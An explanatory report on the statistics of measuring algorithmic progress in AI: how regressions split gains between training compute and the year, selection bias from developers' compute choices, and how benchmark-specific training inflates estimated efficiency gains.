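In their simplest method, Ho and colleagues fit one line through all the models with known training compute, ignoring the year. They expected this to overstate the effect of compute, since later models also had better algorithms. Their main method used the slope within LLaMA generations, which holds the training recipe fixed. In an appendix, they also ran the basic regression on compute and release date together.

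| Method | Gain per tenfold of compute | Gain per year at fixed compute | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, without the year | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Within LLaMA generations | 0.39 | 0.30 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| All models, with the year | 0.28 | 0.37 | 20-fold (7 to 40) |

The paper gives its slopes per unit of natural logarithm, so the figures in the first column are conversions. The paper does not report the compute slope for the last regression, so the 0.28 is calculated from the other two figures in that row.

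The rates in the last column differ sevenfold, yet all three methods imply almost the same overall speed of progress. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, as Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, log compute grows by 0.7 a year. Multiplying the first column by 0.7 and adding the second gives 0.57 in each row, after rounding. Ho and colleagues measured the actual rise at the frontier as 0.55 a year. As with fits A and B, the data determine the total quite well but the division between compute and algorithms badly.

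Ho and colleagues warn that the regression with the year cannot properly separate the contributions of compute and algorithms, because algorithmic improvements are probably strongly correlated with growth in compute. They still think it has some merit because its result is broadly similar to their main one. Calling the results similar seems generous when the regression gives 20-fold and the main estimate is 6-fold, and the main range of 1 to 50 is so wide that few results would have fallen outside it. The regression's narrower range is no reason to prefer its estimate. That range reflects sampling error under the assumption that the regression is right, and errors in measured compute would push the estimate upwards without widening the range.

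The within-generation slope avoids the correlation between compute and the year, but it relies on twelve models from one company. The LLaMA 3.1 models alone give a slope of 0.28, the same as in the regression that includes the year, so measurement error is a plausible but unproven explanation for the low figure.

### The same problem in economics

Economists have faced this problem too. When Robert Solow divided US economic growth between capital, labour and technical change in 1957, all three had been rising for decades. He weighted capital and labour by their shares of national income, instead of estimating their effects from their trends, and attributed the remaining growth to technical change. Those weights are valid if markets pay each input what it adds to output. Economists call the remainder the Solow residual or total factor productivity, and *Disentangling neutral, directional,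 and complementarity effects of technological change* (Feder, 2026) treats it as the neutral part of technical change. The LLaMA method similarly takes the compute coefficient from outside the time series and attributes the remaining progress to algorithms. But benchmark scores have no equivalent of income shares, so AI researchers have to find the coefficient another way.

A theorem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez published in 1978 shows how little a time series can reveal without further assumptions. It concerns how easily firms can substitute machines for workers and whether technical change favours one over the other. Stewart and Li explain in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?* that the complete market history of a single economy is compatible with any value of either property. An economist can estimate either one only by assuming something about the form of technical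 change, and the estimate depends partly on that assumption.

Later researchers assumed that the efficiency of capital and labour grew along smooth paths, and got encouraging results on US and European data. Stewart and Li applied the same model to Canadian data for 1961 to 2012 and found several quite different sets of estimates that fitted well, with no convincing way to choose between them. The basic regression for AI makes a similar assumption, that algorithmic progress follows a straight line in the year. If algorithmic progress could follow any path, and every system in a given year used the same compute, the data could not be used to estimate b, however irregularly compute grew.

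The closest parallel is the learning curve, which relates a product's unit cost to its cumulative production. Costs may also fall for outside reasons, such as better materials, which economists represent with a time trend. If production grows at a steady rate, cumulative production eventually does too, and it becomes as hard to separate from the time trend as compute is from the year. Leaving out the trend then overstates the effect of learning. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned about using such curves in energy and climate models, where an exaggerated learning rate makes a technology look cheaper to develop than it is.

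Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, separated the effects of experience and time by studying US military production in the Second World War, which depended far more on the needs of the war than on prices. Output rose and then fell, as INET Oxford's *INET Researcher Seminar* explains, so production and cumulative production were less closely correlated with time. This allowed the researchers to estimate both effects, and they attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the time trend.

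### Small models late, large models early

AI has had no such reversal in total compute, but a regression can do without one if it includes systems whose compute is unusual for their date. Suppose the laboratory in the first example trains a model in year five with only the compute it used in year zero. Fit A predicts a gain of 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 log-odds over the original model, and fit B predicts 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. A single test of this model could rule out one of the fits. A model with ten times the normal compute for its year would also help, because it should beat the trend by 1 log-odds under fit A and by 0.5 under fit B.

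The more such models a sample has, the less the year inflates the variance. Over eight years of fourfold annual growth, the trend alone gives log compute a standard deviation of about 1.4. The variance inflation is 9 if log compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 among models from the same year, but only 2 if that standard deviation is 1.4. A short period also helps, because compute has less time to grow. The 809 language models that Mertens and colleagues studied came out within two and a half years, and their training compute differed 1,321-fold between the 5th and the 95th percentile. Even if typical compute grew fourfold a year, the trend would explain only about a fifth of that variation, and the variance inflation would be about 1.2. For the 80 ImageNet models in the 2022 revision, it is about 1.3.

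Ho and colleagues also used late, small models directly. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model to reach it, and tracked how much less compute later models in the band needed. The estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Comparing two models released close together can be very misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a month of algorithmic progress would imply a 244-million-fold improvement a year.

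Developers also often train late, small models on the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation. The small model's own training compute then leaves out much of the computation behind its performance, and a regression would attribute the effect of the larger model's compute to the year. Ho and colleagues therefore left known distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them lowered the rate only from 6-fold to 5-fold a year, but companies do not always disclose distillation, so some distilled models may have been in both samples.

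## A year term inside the scaling law, and the bias when compute follows algorithm quality

The regressions so far add the year as a separate term beside compute. In 2022 researchers began to put it inside a scaling law, an equation for how a network's error or loss falls as its size, training data and training compute grow. The year then multiplies the inputs, so the same dataset or the same compute counts for more in a later network. This makes the equation more realistic, but the year still stands in for the quality of the algorithms. If developers with better algorithms tend to use more or less compute than their rivals, the estimates will be biased whichever equation is used. In this section, compute means training compute.

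### ImageNet with two bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu extended the ImageNet data of Thompson and colleagues to 124 models, with at most three from any paper. They left out re-implementations of older networks, whose reported results they found unreliable. Their equation makes accuracy the product of two fractions, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(X) × σ(Z)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a fraction, so accuracy can never pass 100%. With their estimates filled in, the two parts are

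X = 0.889 + 0.159·(Y − 2012) + 0.154·ln(compute)

Z = 1.783 + 0.019·(Y − 2012) + 0.063·ln(images)

where Y is the year, and compute and the number of training images are multiples of what AlexNet used in 2012. For AlexNet itself the year terms and the logarithms are all zero. The compute fraction is then 71% and the data fraction 86%, and their product is 61%, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%.

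The equation also predicts accuracy for combinations of compute, data and algorithms that no published network has used. With AlexNet's compute and images but the algorithms of 2022, accuracy would be 81%. With the same images, the algorithms of 2012 and a thousand times the compute, it would be 75%. No amount of compute could take the 2012 algorithms past 86% on those images, because the data fraction would still limit accuracy.

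Doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to X, and each year adds 0.159, so better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data and got an average doubling time of nine months, with a 95% interval from under four months to 25. At that average, the compute needed for a given accuracy fell about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.4 to 10. The revised regression of Thompson and colleagues, which simply adds the year, implies 2.2-fold, so changing the form of the equation made little difference to the rate here.

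Almost all of the progress is in compute efficiency. The year coefficient for data, 0.019, is not distinguishable from zero, so it gives no clear evidence that later algorithms learned more from each image.

Erdil and Besiroglu's rate is faster than that of Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, which makes algorithms look less important, but their own figures hardly support this. The halving time from their equation does fall to 0.7 months for 88% accuracy, which the 2012 algorithms could barely approach, but at 60%, close to AlexNet's level, it is still only 7.7 months. The simpler explanation is that their estimate is imprecise, since 16 months is well within its interval.

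The Shapley shares depend heavily on which two networks are compared. Algorithms get 71% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but 25% for the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network with far more compute and data. Epoch AI summarised the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data.

The data were barely enough to fit an equation with this many coefficients. Quite different sets of coefficients fitted almost equally well, and in about 5% of the resamples the data coefficients took unrealistic values. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added priors that pull coefficients towards zero unless the data clearly support other values. They would have preferred to estimate algorithmic quality separately for each year, but they had too few early networks. They assumed a constant rate of progress instead, so their result cannot show whether progress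 sped up or slowed down.

### The same idea for language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues began with the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2022, and let each part of it shrink with the year:

L = E + (A/N^α)·exp(−α_year·(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·exp(−β_year·(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is from having only D tokens of training text. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they fall as the model and the dataset grow. Y is the publication date, and Y₀ is a reference year. For a fixed model size and dataset, α_year and β_year give the yearly percentage fall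 in each term, which the equation attributes to better algorithms.

The year term in the data part is equivalent to a larger dataset. Moving the exponential inside the power gives

(B/D^β)·exp(−β_year·(Y − Y₀)) = B / (D·exp((β_year/β)·(Y − Y₀)))^β

so after Y − Y₀ years the model behaves as if its dataset were exp((β_year/β)·(Y − Y₀)) times larger. Ho and colleagues call this the effective data, and it grows at the rate β_year/β. Effective model size grows at α_year/α in the same way. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Each of them is a year coefficient divided by a scaling coefficient, just like g/b in the basic regression.

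Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from around 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 of these they had the date, model size, dataset size and loss on one of three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and the third Penn Treebank. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The main fit keeps at most three models per paper, so that a paper with many similar models does not get too much weight.

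Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

The estimates behind this total are much less certain than the total. For model size, α is 0.068 and α_year is 0.004. For data, β is 0.040 and β_year is 0.036. The ratios of α_year to α and β_year to β are 0.06 and 0.9, which suggest that nearly all of the progress is in the use of data, though neither year coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero. When one is high in a resample, the other is low, so the fit can reliably estimate only their combined effect. The same problem arises with compute and the year when they rise together.

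### How much depends on the equation

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. They also changed several assumptions in their preferred version.

| Version | Halving time, months | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ten best versions together | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9-fold (1.6 to 256) |
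| With an irreducible loss | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 2.6-fold (1.6 to 7.2) |
| Allowing for similar models from one paper | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 18) |
| Counting repeated text each time a model reads it | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 11-fold (1.5 to 380) |

The last column converts the halving times into yearly falls. Most of the central estimates agree closely, except the one in the last row. It comes from a smaller sample because the researchers dropped about 90 models for which they did not know how often the text was repeated. When they instead assumed a single pass through the text for those models, the halving time went back to about nine months. The intervals are a better guide than the central estimates to what the data can show. The interval for the ten best versions together runs from a 1.6-fold to a 256-fold fall a year.

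One version, which replaced model size and dataset size with compute alone, gave very different results. It is the version closest to the basic regression. The exponent on compute fell to 0.004, and the halving time was between one and five months. Its squared prediction error was 0.72, compared with about 0.05 for the others. Ho and colleagues blame the missing distinction between size and data. An equation in compute alone treats a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as equivalent to a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, and in their sample the ratio of parameters to tokens varied by more than five orders of magnitude. Because compute alone was a bad measure of the useful input, the fit attributed little of the improvement to compute and the rest to the year.

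Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement between pairs of well-known models to more compute and data, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. A rougher calculation also gives compute the larger share. At their estimated rate, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. In logarithms, compute accounts for 58% of the product of the two. They were wary of the 22,000 figure because they could not see a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

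These results stop in 2023 and leave out post-training, the further training that developers now use to teach a finished language model to reason or follow instructions. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, reviewed later work in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With updated data, the interval for the 2024 estimate had widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, around the same central figure. A 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker was also about 3-fold, while one by Scher had a median of 16-fold. Ho's own guess, with post-training included, was 10-fold, and he gave 80% odds that the truth was between 2-fold and 50-fold. The source of the measured gains is also disputed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may explain most of them.

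### Developers who know how good their algorithms are

More data would narrow those intervals but would not address the objection in Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (August 2025). In Ho and colleagues' equation, algorithmic quality depends only on the date. Taken literally, the equation implies that every developer in 2025 has equally good algorithms, so Anthropic could not be ahead of xAI, nor xAI ahead of a university. Whitfill keeps the exponential trend but lets each model's algorithmic quality lie above or below it.

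This is surely right as a description of the industry, given the 41-fold gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When quality varies at a given date, the measured rate of progress also depends on which models one tracks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues used the same line through all their models to estimate a rate of 3.5-fold a year for the most efficient models to date and 2.7-fold for the most capable ones.

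Variation in algorithm quality biases the estimate because developers choose how much compute to use, usually after testing their algorithms in smaller experiments. A developer who knows that its methods are unusually good may choose a larger training run, or a smaller one if that is enough. Either way, the models with the most compute for their date also differ from the others in algorithm quality. The researcher observes compute but not quality, so the estimated effect of compute includes the effect of quality. If quality varied independently of compute, it would only add noise.

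The basic regression shows what happens to the coefficients. Let q be the quality of a model's algorithms relative to the trend for its date, in the same units as log compute, so that q = 1 means algorithms worth ten times more compute. Performance is then

p = a + b·c + g·t + b·q + error.

Suppose log compute grows by m a year, along the trend c₀ + m·t. Let k be the slope of q on log compute among models of the same date. If k is 0.2, a developer who uses ten times the normal compute has algorithms that are worth another factor of 10^0.2, or 1.6. Then

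q = k·(c − c₀ − m·t) + a remainder unrelated to c or t.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

p = constant + b·(1 + k)·c + (g − b·k·m)·t + error.

The regression therefore estimates b·(1 + k) instead of b, and g − b·k·m instead of g. Both are wrong, in opposite directions, and more data will not correct either one. Dividing the second by the first and subtracting the true g/b gives the bias in the exponent of the rate:

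bias = −(g/b + m)·k/(1 + k).

Both g/b and m are positive if algorithms improve and compute grows. So the regression underestimates algorithmic progress when k is positive and overestimates it when k is negative. The result requires k to be above −1. Below that, developers with more compute would have algorithms so much worse that their models would perform worse than other models of the same date.

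Whitfill proves this for the data term of the scaling law. He assumes that the irreducible loss is zero and that the model is large enough for its size not to limit its performance. The logarithm of the loss is then linear in the year and the logarithm of the dataset's size, and the derivation is the same with data in place of compute. He expects the problem to affect almost every estimate of algorithmic progress from observational data, which would include the ImageNet estimates.

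In the earlier example, Fit A (b = 1, g = 0.4, with compute growing fourfold a year) shows how large the error can be.

| | k = −0.2 | k = 0 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated compute coefficient | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Estimated year coefficient | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Estimated rate of algorithmic progress | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |

The total yearly gain is 1.0 in all three columns, so nothing in the fit would warn the researcher that the division was wrong.

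A slope k of 0.2 is not extreme. The 41-fold gap in efficiency implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 in q, if q is normally distributed. The base-10 logarithm of compute for the same models has a standard deviation of about 0.95. With those spreads, a correlation of only 0.3 between quality and compute gives a k of 0.2. This value of k may be somewhat too high, since some of the 41-fold gap must come from noisy scores and errors in measured compute.

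### More compute or less?

Whitfill is unsure whether the correlation is positive or negative. It may be positive because the companies with the largest datasets tend to have strong engineering teams, and teams that build good data pipelines probably also have good algorithms.

For the opposite case, he imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model. If Anthropic only cares about winning, and its algorithms are good enough to win with a modest dataset, it has no reason to use a larger one. xAI needs more data just to stay close. Better algorithms would then go with less data. GPT-5 seems to fit this pattern, since it matched Grok 4 with far less compute. But one pair of models is weak evidence about the whole industry, and the balance could easily have changed over the years, because a university group in 2016 with a clever design and two graphics processors was in a very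 different position from a company deciding how to spend a billion dollars.

### The simulation

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated it with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 language-model study. He set β to 0.37 and the true growth in effective data to 45% a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues had found. He gave each model a random departure from the trend in quality and varied the correlation between that departure and the logarithm of dataset size. He ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation.

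| Correlation of quality with dataset size | Estimated growth in effective data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% a year | 9 months |
| 0 | 45% a year (true value) | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 16.5% a year | 50 months |

The percentages are continuous growth rates, and the doubling times are calculated from them. Both biased results agree with the formula above if k is about 0.25 in size and the datasets grow about 2.6-fold a year. Because the formula has 1 + k in the denominator, a negative correlation inflates the estimate by more than an equally strong positive one reduces it.

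The size of the error depends on how much algorithm quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume. He set the standard deviation of quality to half the average gain from the time trend, and he warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously.

### An exponent of 0.37 or 0.04

Whitfill also looked for signs of the bias in published estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues, and a later replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated β at about 0.37. They used training runs that kept the algorithm fixed and varied the model and dataset, so selection could not have affected the result. The observational fit of Ho and colleagues gives 0.04. A negative correlation between quality and data would make the estimate too low.

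The rate of progress in using data is β_year/β, so replacing β = 0.04 with 0.37 makes that progress about nine times slower. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed for a given loss would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months. That would be much slower than the two-year doubling usually associated with computer hardware.

Ho and colleagues noticed the gap in 2024 and attributed it to the scale of the models in their data. Their fit implies that loss falls roughly as compute^(−0.05). This exponent is far from the value of about −0.3 that they attribute to Hoffmann and colleagues, but almost the same as the −0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. When Ho and colleagues plotted the two earlier laws together, the slopes were similar in the middle range of compute and diverged for much smaller or larger models. About 80%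 of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, mostly in the range where the two laws are hard to tell apart.

The agreement with Kaplan and colleagues is good evidence for the original authors' view. Kaplan's team also ran controlled experiments, so selection between developers cannot explain the low exponent they found.

The irreducible loss, E, probably explains a large part of the difference. Hoffmann's exponents describe only the part of the loss above E, while the preferred equation of Ho and colleagues sets E to zero, so their exponents describe the whole loss. If a model has a loss of 2.5, of which 1.7 is irreducible, cutting the other 0.8 by 10% lowers the whole loss by only about 3%. Fitting an equation without E therefore gives a much smaller exponent for the same improvement. Ho and colleagues considered this explanation and gave it little weight,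 because adding E to their equation left the exponents almost unchanged. But the fitted value of E was very close to zero, which made the two equations nearly the same, so the check could not reveal much.

The ninefold figure has another problem. It corrects β but leaves β_year unchanged, whereas Whitfill's own theorem implies that selection that makes β too low also makes β_year too high, by an amount that depends on how fast datasets grow. In his simplified equation, if selection alone had lowered β from 0.37 to 0.04, the true year coefficient would be 0.036 − 0.33·m, where m is the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. This is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and in his simulation they appear to have grown 2.6-fold a year. A negative coefficient would mean that language-model algorithms got worse between 2012 and 2023, which nobody believes. Selection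 may still have biased the estimate, but something else must account for much of the gap between the two exponents.

Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate and says the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

### The reply, and what could remove the bias

Anson Ho accepted the objection in his February 2026 review for Epoch AI. He wrote that the assumption of equal quality across developers is "clearly false", and that Whitfill's argument is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He repeated the ninefold figure as a possibility, apparently without mentioning the problem with β_year. He also said that Whitfill had found a bug in the paper's code that had little effect on the numbers.

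Ho still thinks required compute falls several-fold a year, partly because different methods agree. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because nearly all the methods use models whose developers chose their own compute, so they could share the same bias. He also compares two OpenAI models that used the same amount of training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The later model scores much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Ho puts the implied rate at 2- to 5-fold a year. Because compute is equal, the difference in scores does not depend on a compute coefficient. Ho did need one to convert that difference into a compute saving, and he took it from the trend across OpenAI's earlier models, which improved in both compute and algorithms. If that trend overstates how much compute raises scores, the true rate is higher than 2- to 5-fold a year.

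Comparing models from the same company is a partial remedy. The developer terms in the regression of Mertens and colleagues do this by removing any lasting advantage one company has over another. Replacing the regression's release periods with a linear or curved trend in the month of publication barely changed the estimated advantages. But if a company saves its largest training runs for its best new methods, the developer term cannot correct for the remaining correlation between algorithm quality and compute among that company's models.

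Whitfill suggests two ways to remove the bias entirely. Researchers could randomly assign compute or algorithms in an experiment, or they could find an instrument, something that changes how much compute a developer uses without affecting its algorithms. A late delivery of chips might qualify if it forced a company to shrink a training run it had already designed. Export controls on chips would provide data on many developers at once, but they probably affect algorithms too, since a developer that is short of chips has a strong reason to work on efficiency. Ho and Whitfill later wrote *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, about whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off an explosion of progress. They argue that the data and assumptions behind that debate are shakier than most people realise.

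## What the year coefficient measures

Randomly assigning compute would remove selection bias from the compute coefficient, but the year coefficient would still measure more than algorithmic progress. It captures everything missing from the equation that changes over time and affects performance. For language models, that includes better data, training on questions like those in the benchmark, and computation after training.

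### What the year absorbs

Suppose performance also depends on some quantity z that the researcher does not observe, such as how much practice a model has had at multiple-choice questions:

p = a + b·c + g·t + h·z + error.

If z rises by s a year among models with the same compute, a regression without z gives a year coefficient of g + h·s instead of g. A researcher with a coefficient of 0.4 cannot tell whether algorithms improved by 0.4 a year, or by 0.1 while z added 0.3. Several variables could be z.

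| What changes over the years | Why measured training compute misses it | Is it a better way of learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Better training data | Operations reflect the amount of text, not its quality | Arguably |
| Distillation from a larger model | The total leaves out the larger model's training | Partly; the rest is another model's compute |
| Post-training | It has a large effect for few operations | Yes, though often only for certain tasks |
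| Training aimed at the benchmark | It needs very few operations | Not if other tasks gain nothing |
| Longer computation at answer time | It happens after training | No, it is compute |
| Experiments before the final run | The total covers only the final run | The discoveries are; their cost is compute |
| Which models developers publish | It is a property of the sample | No |

In a sense every row counts as algorithmic progress, because each can lower the training compute that goes with a given score. But the rows have different implications for the future. A model that has learned the format of a multiple-choice test can't gain from learning it again. Computing longer for each answer adds to the company's costs every time the model is used.

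### Practice for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured one of these effects in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by giving every model the same training for the test task. Training on the test task means using knowledge of the evaluation when training a model. A developer might add questions and answers to the pre-training text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark results. This differs from cheating because the test questions need not appear in the training data.

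The researchers split 56 base models, which have had no instruction-tuning, into two groups at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. The groups were about eleven months apart on average, so the difference between them is close to a year coefficient. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

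They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU, the data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. This used very little compute compared with pre-training. Older models often improved a great deal and newer ones much less, so the gap between them almost disappeared.

| Test | Gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in points | Gap after the same practice |
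|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, cut to four choices | 4.9 | 1.6 |

The table gives only the size of each gap. After practice, only the 2.4-point gap on MMLU-Pro is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Even after so much fine-tuning, models with more compute still scored higher. Compute and a term for recency together explained 99% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' MMLU scores.

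The researchers also reproduced the gap using only the older models. Fine-tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger margins than the newer models had.

The clearest evidence of what the newer models had learned comes from changing the format of the questions. ARC tests school science and HellaSwag tests common sense. Researchers usually score both by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability, without showing it the options. Scored that way, the newer models had no significant advantage on either test. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, their lead fell to less than a point when they no longer saw the options. So the newer models' advantage at equal compute came mostly from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, not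 from knowing more.

If so, better methods of learning would account for almost none of the year coefficient on MMLU and GSM8K. In a causal version of the analysis, the part of the newer models' advantage that does not come from practice is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is imprecise enough that about a third of the original 19 points could still come from something other than practice. Both estimates are also based on the assumption that the fine-tuning gave every model as much practice as it could benefit from.

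The comparison also misses a real improvement in how little compute models need to run. Newer models tend to be smaller and trained on more text than is optimal for their training compute under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B on similar training compute, but it has about a ninth of the parameters, so it takes far less compute to run. A regression on training compute shows no progress between the two.

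The result for MMLU-Pro is weaker. Practice removed a third of the gap on the original test, which has ten choices per question, and two thirds on a version cut to four choices. Most of the practice questions had four choices, so the researchers suspect that practice more like the original test would have removed more of the gap there.

### Better data for a particular test

Improvements in data quality are hard to separate from gains that come from training on text similar to the benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that chooses pre-training text to match a set of benchmarks. Models trained on the chosen text needed 4.7 times less compute to reach the same average score on those benchmarks as models trained on unfiltered text. If the compute needed for a given score falls 3-fold a year, as several estimates suggest, then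 choosing the text was equivalent to nearly a year and a half of progress.

Some of that saving is specific to the benchmarks. When the researchers chose text to match a single benchmark, the score on that benchmark rose but scores on others often fell. Against DCLM-Baseline, a dataset that others had already filtered for quality, the saving was only 1.8-fold. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the designers of that filter used a popular post-training dataset as their model of good text, so "higher quality" may partly mean more text that resembles the test.

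### Periods and developers instead of a trend

The regression of Mertens and colleagues, which uses release periods instead of a straight line in the year, is

log-odds of the MMLU-Pro score = constant + b·c + period effect + developer effect + error.

The period effects measure how much better models were in October 2023 to June 2024, and in July 2024 to March 2025, than in the year before, comparing models with the same compute and from the same developer or group of developers. They can take any values, so progress need not be steady.

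Progress looks uneven. The second period is 0.70 log-odds above the first, and the third is 0.69 above the first. The third period's effect gives the 7.5-fold fall in required compute, or about 3.5-fold a year between the middles of the first and last periods. But all of that fall came between the first and second periods. A linear trend would have spread it evenly and made progress appear to be continuing when the sample ended.

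The jump also comes within about a month of the date at which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split their models into older and newer groups. It appears on the same benchmark, where practice removed between a third and two thirds of the newer models' advantage. If the period effect shrank in the same proportions, the 7.5-fold fall would become 3.8-fold or 1.9-fold. This is a rough guide, because the two studies use different models and one measures scores in points. The closeness of the dates suggests that test preparation may explain part of the jump, but a regression with period effects cannot show whether developers learned to train better models or to prepare them better for the test.

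The estimate of shared progress also depends heavily on which developers and models are in the sample. Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on three smaller samples, but they give a compute saving only for the full sample. The other savings below, and all the ranges, were calculated for this report from their published coefficients.

| Sample | Models | Compute coefficient | Last period against first | Fall in required compute | Rough 95% range |
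|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 (0.19) | 0.69 (0.13) | 7.5-fold | 3.6 to 16 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 (0.14) | 0.31 (0.23) | 2.2-fold | 0.7 to 7 |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.10 (0.24) | 0.26 (0.47) | 1.7-fold | 0.25 to 12 |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.47 (0.12) | 0.80 (0.27) | 51-fold | 4 to 700 |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. A range that extends below 1 means that required compute may have risen. The ranges are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the compute coefficient.

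These errors are so wide that the four estimates may differ only by chance. But if the drop from 7.5-fold to 2.2-fold is real, a good part of the "shared" progress was small developers catching up with methods the major ones already had.

The 51-fold figure comes more from a low compute coefficient than from a large period effect. With the coefficient of 0.89 for all major developers, the same period effect would give only an 8-fold fall. The low coefficient might mean that extra compute improves large models less. It might also come from errors in measured compute, because this half of the sample contains all the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose compute outsiders have to estimate.

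### Checks on the time terms

In an appendix, Mertens and colleagues also replace the three periods with quarters. The developer effects and the division of the variation in scores hardly change, as with a linear or curved trend in the month of publication. This is good evidence that the developer effects do not come from companies releasing models at different times. The researchers do not report the compute saving from shared progress for these versions, so the checks provide little evidence about how robust the 7.5-fold figure is.

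Mertens and colleagues also check whether the compute coefficient changes over time, as it would if newer algorithms turned extra compute into performance more effectively. It is 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. The increase of 0.16 from first to third has a standard error of 0.19, so it is not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the coefficient stayed constant, because the data are also compatible with it having nearly doubled or fallen somewhat.

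The results depend partly on the benchmark. On the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH, the compute saving from shared progress is 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles rises from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers worked on mathematics in particular. If so, the year coefficient here also includes the effect of what developers chose to work on.

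### What developer effects repair and hide

Developer effects correct for selection bias between companies, but not within them. Suppose one company has excellent methods and publishes only small models, while another has ordinary methods and publishes only large ones. A regression without developer effects would underestimate b, because the small models would look too good for their compute. Adding developer effects means that b comes from comparing each company's larger models with its own smaller ones.

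DeepSeek is estimated to get 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft and Nvidia around 60 times as much. Mertens and colleagues call this advantage "secret sauce", which includes good datasets, teacher models and fine-tuning as well as engineering skill.

Training on the test task could also account for some of the year coefficient. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three families of models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 performed clearly better for its compute than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After the same fine-tuning, all three families followed about the same trend. The researchers conclude that training on the test task may be the main way developers improve measured compute efficiency.

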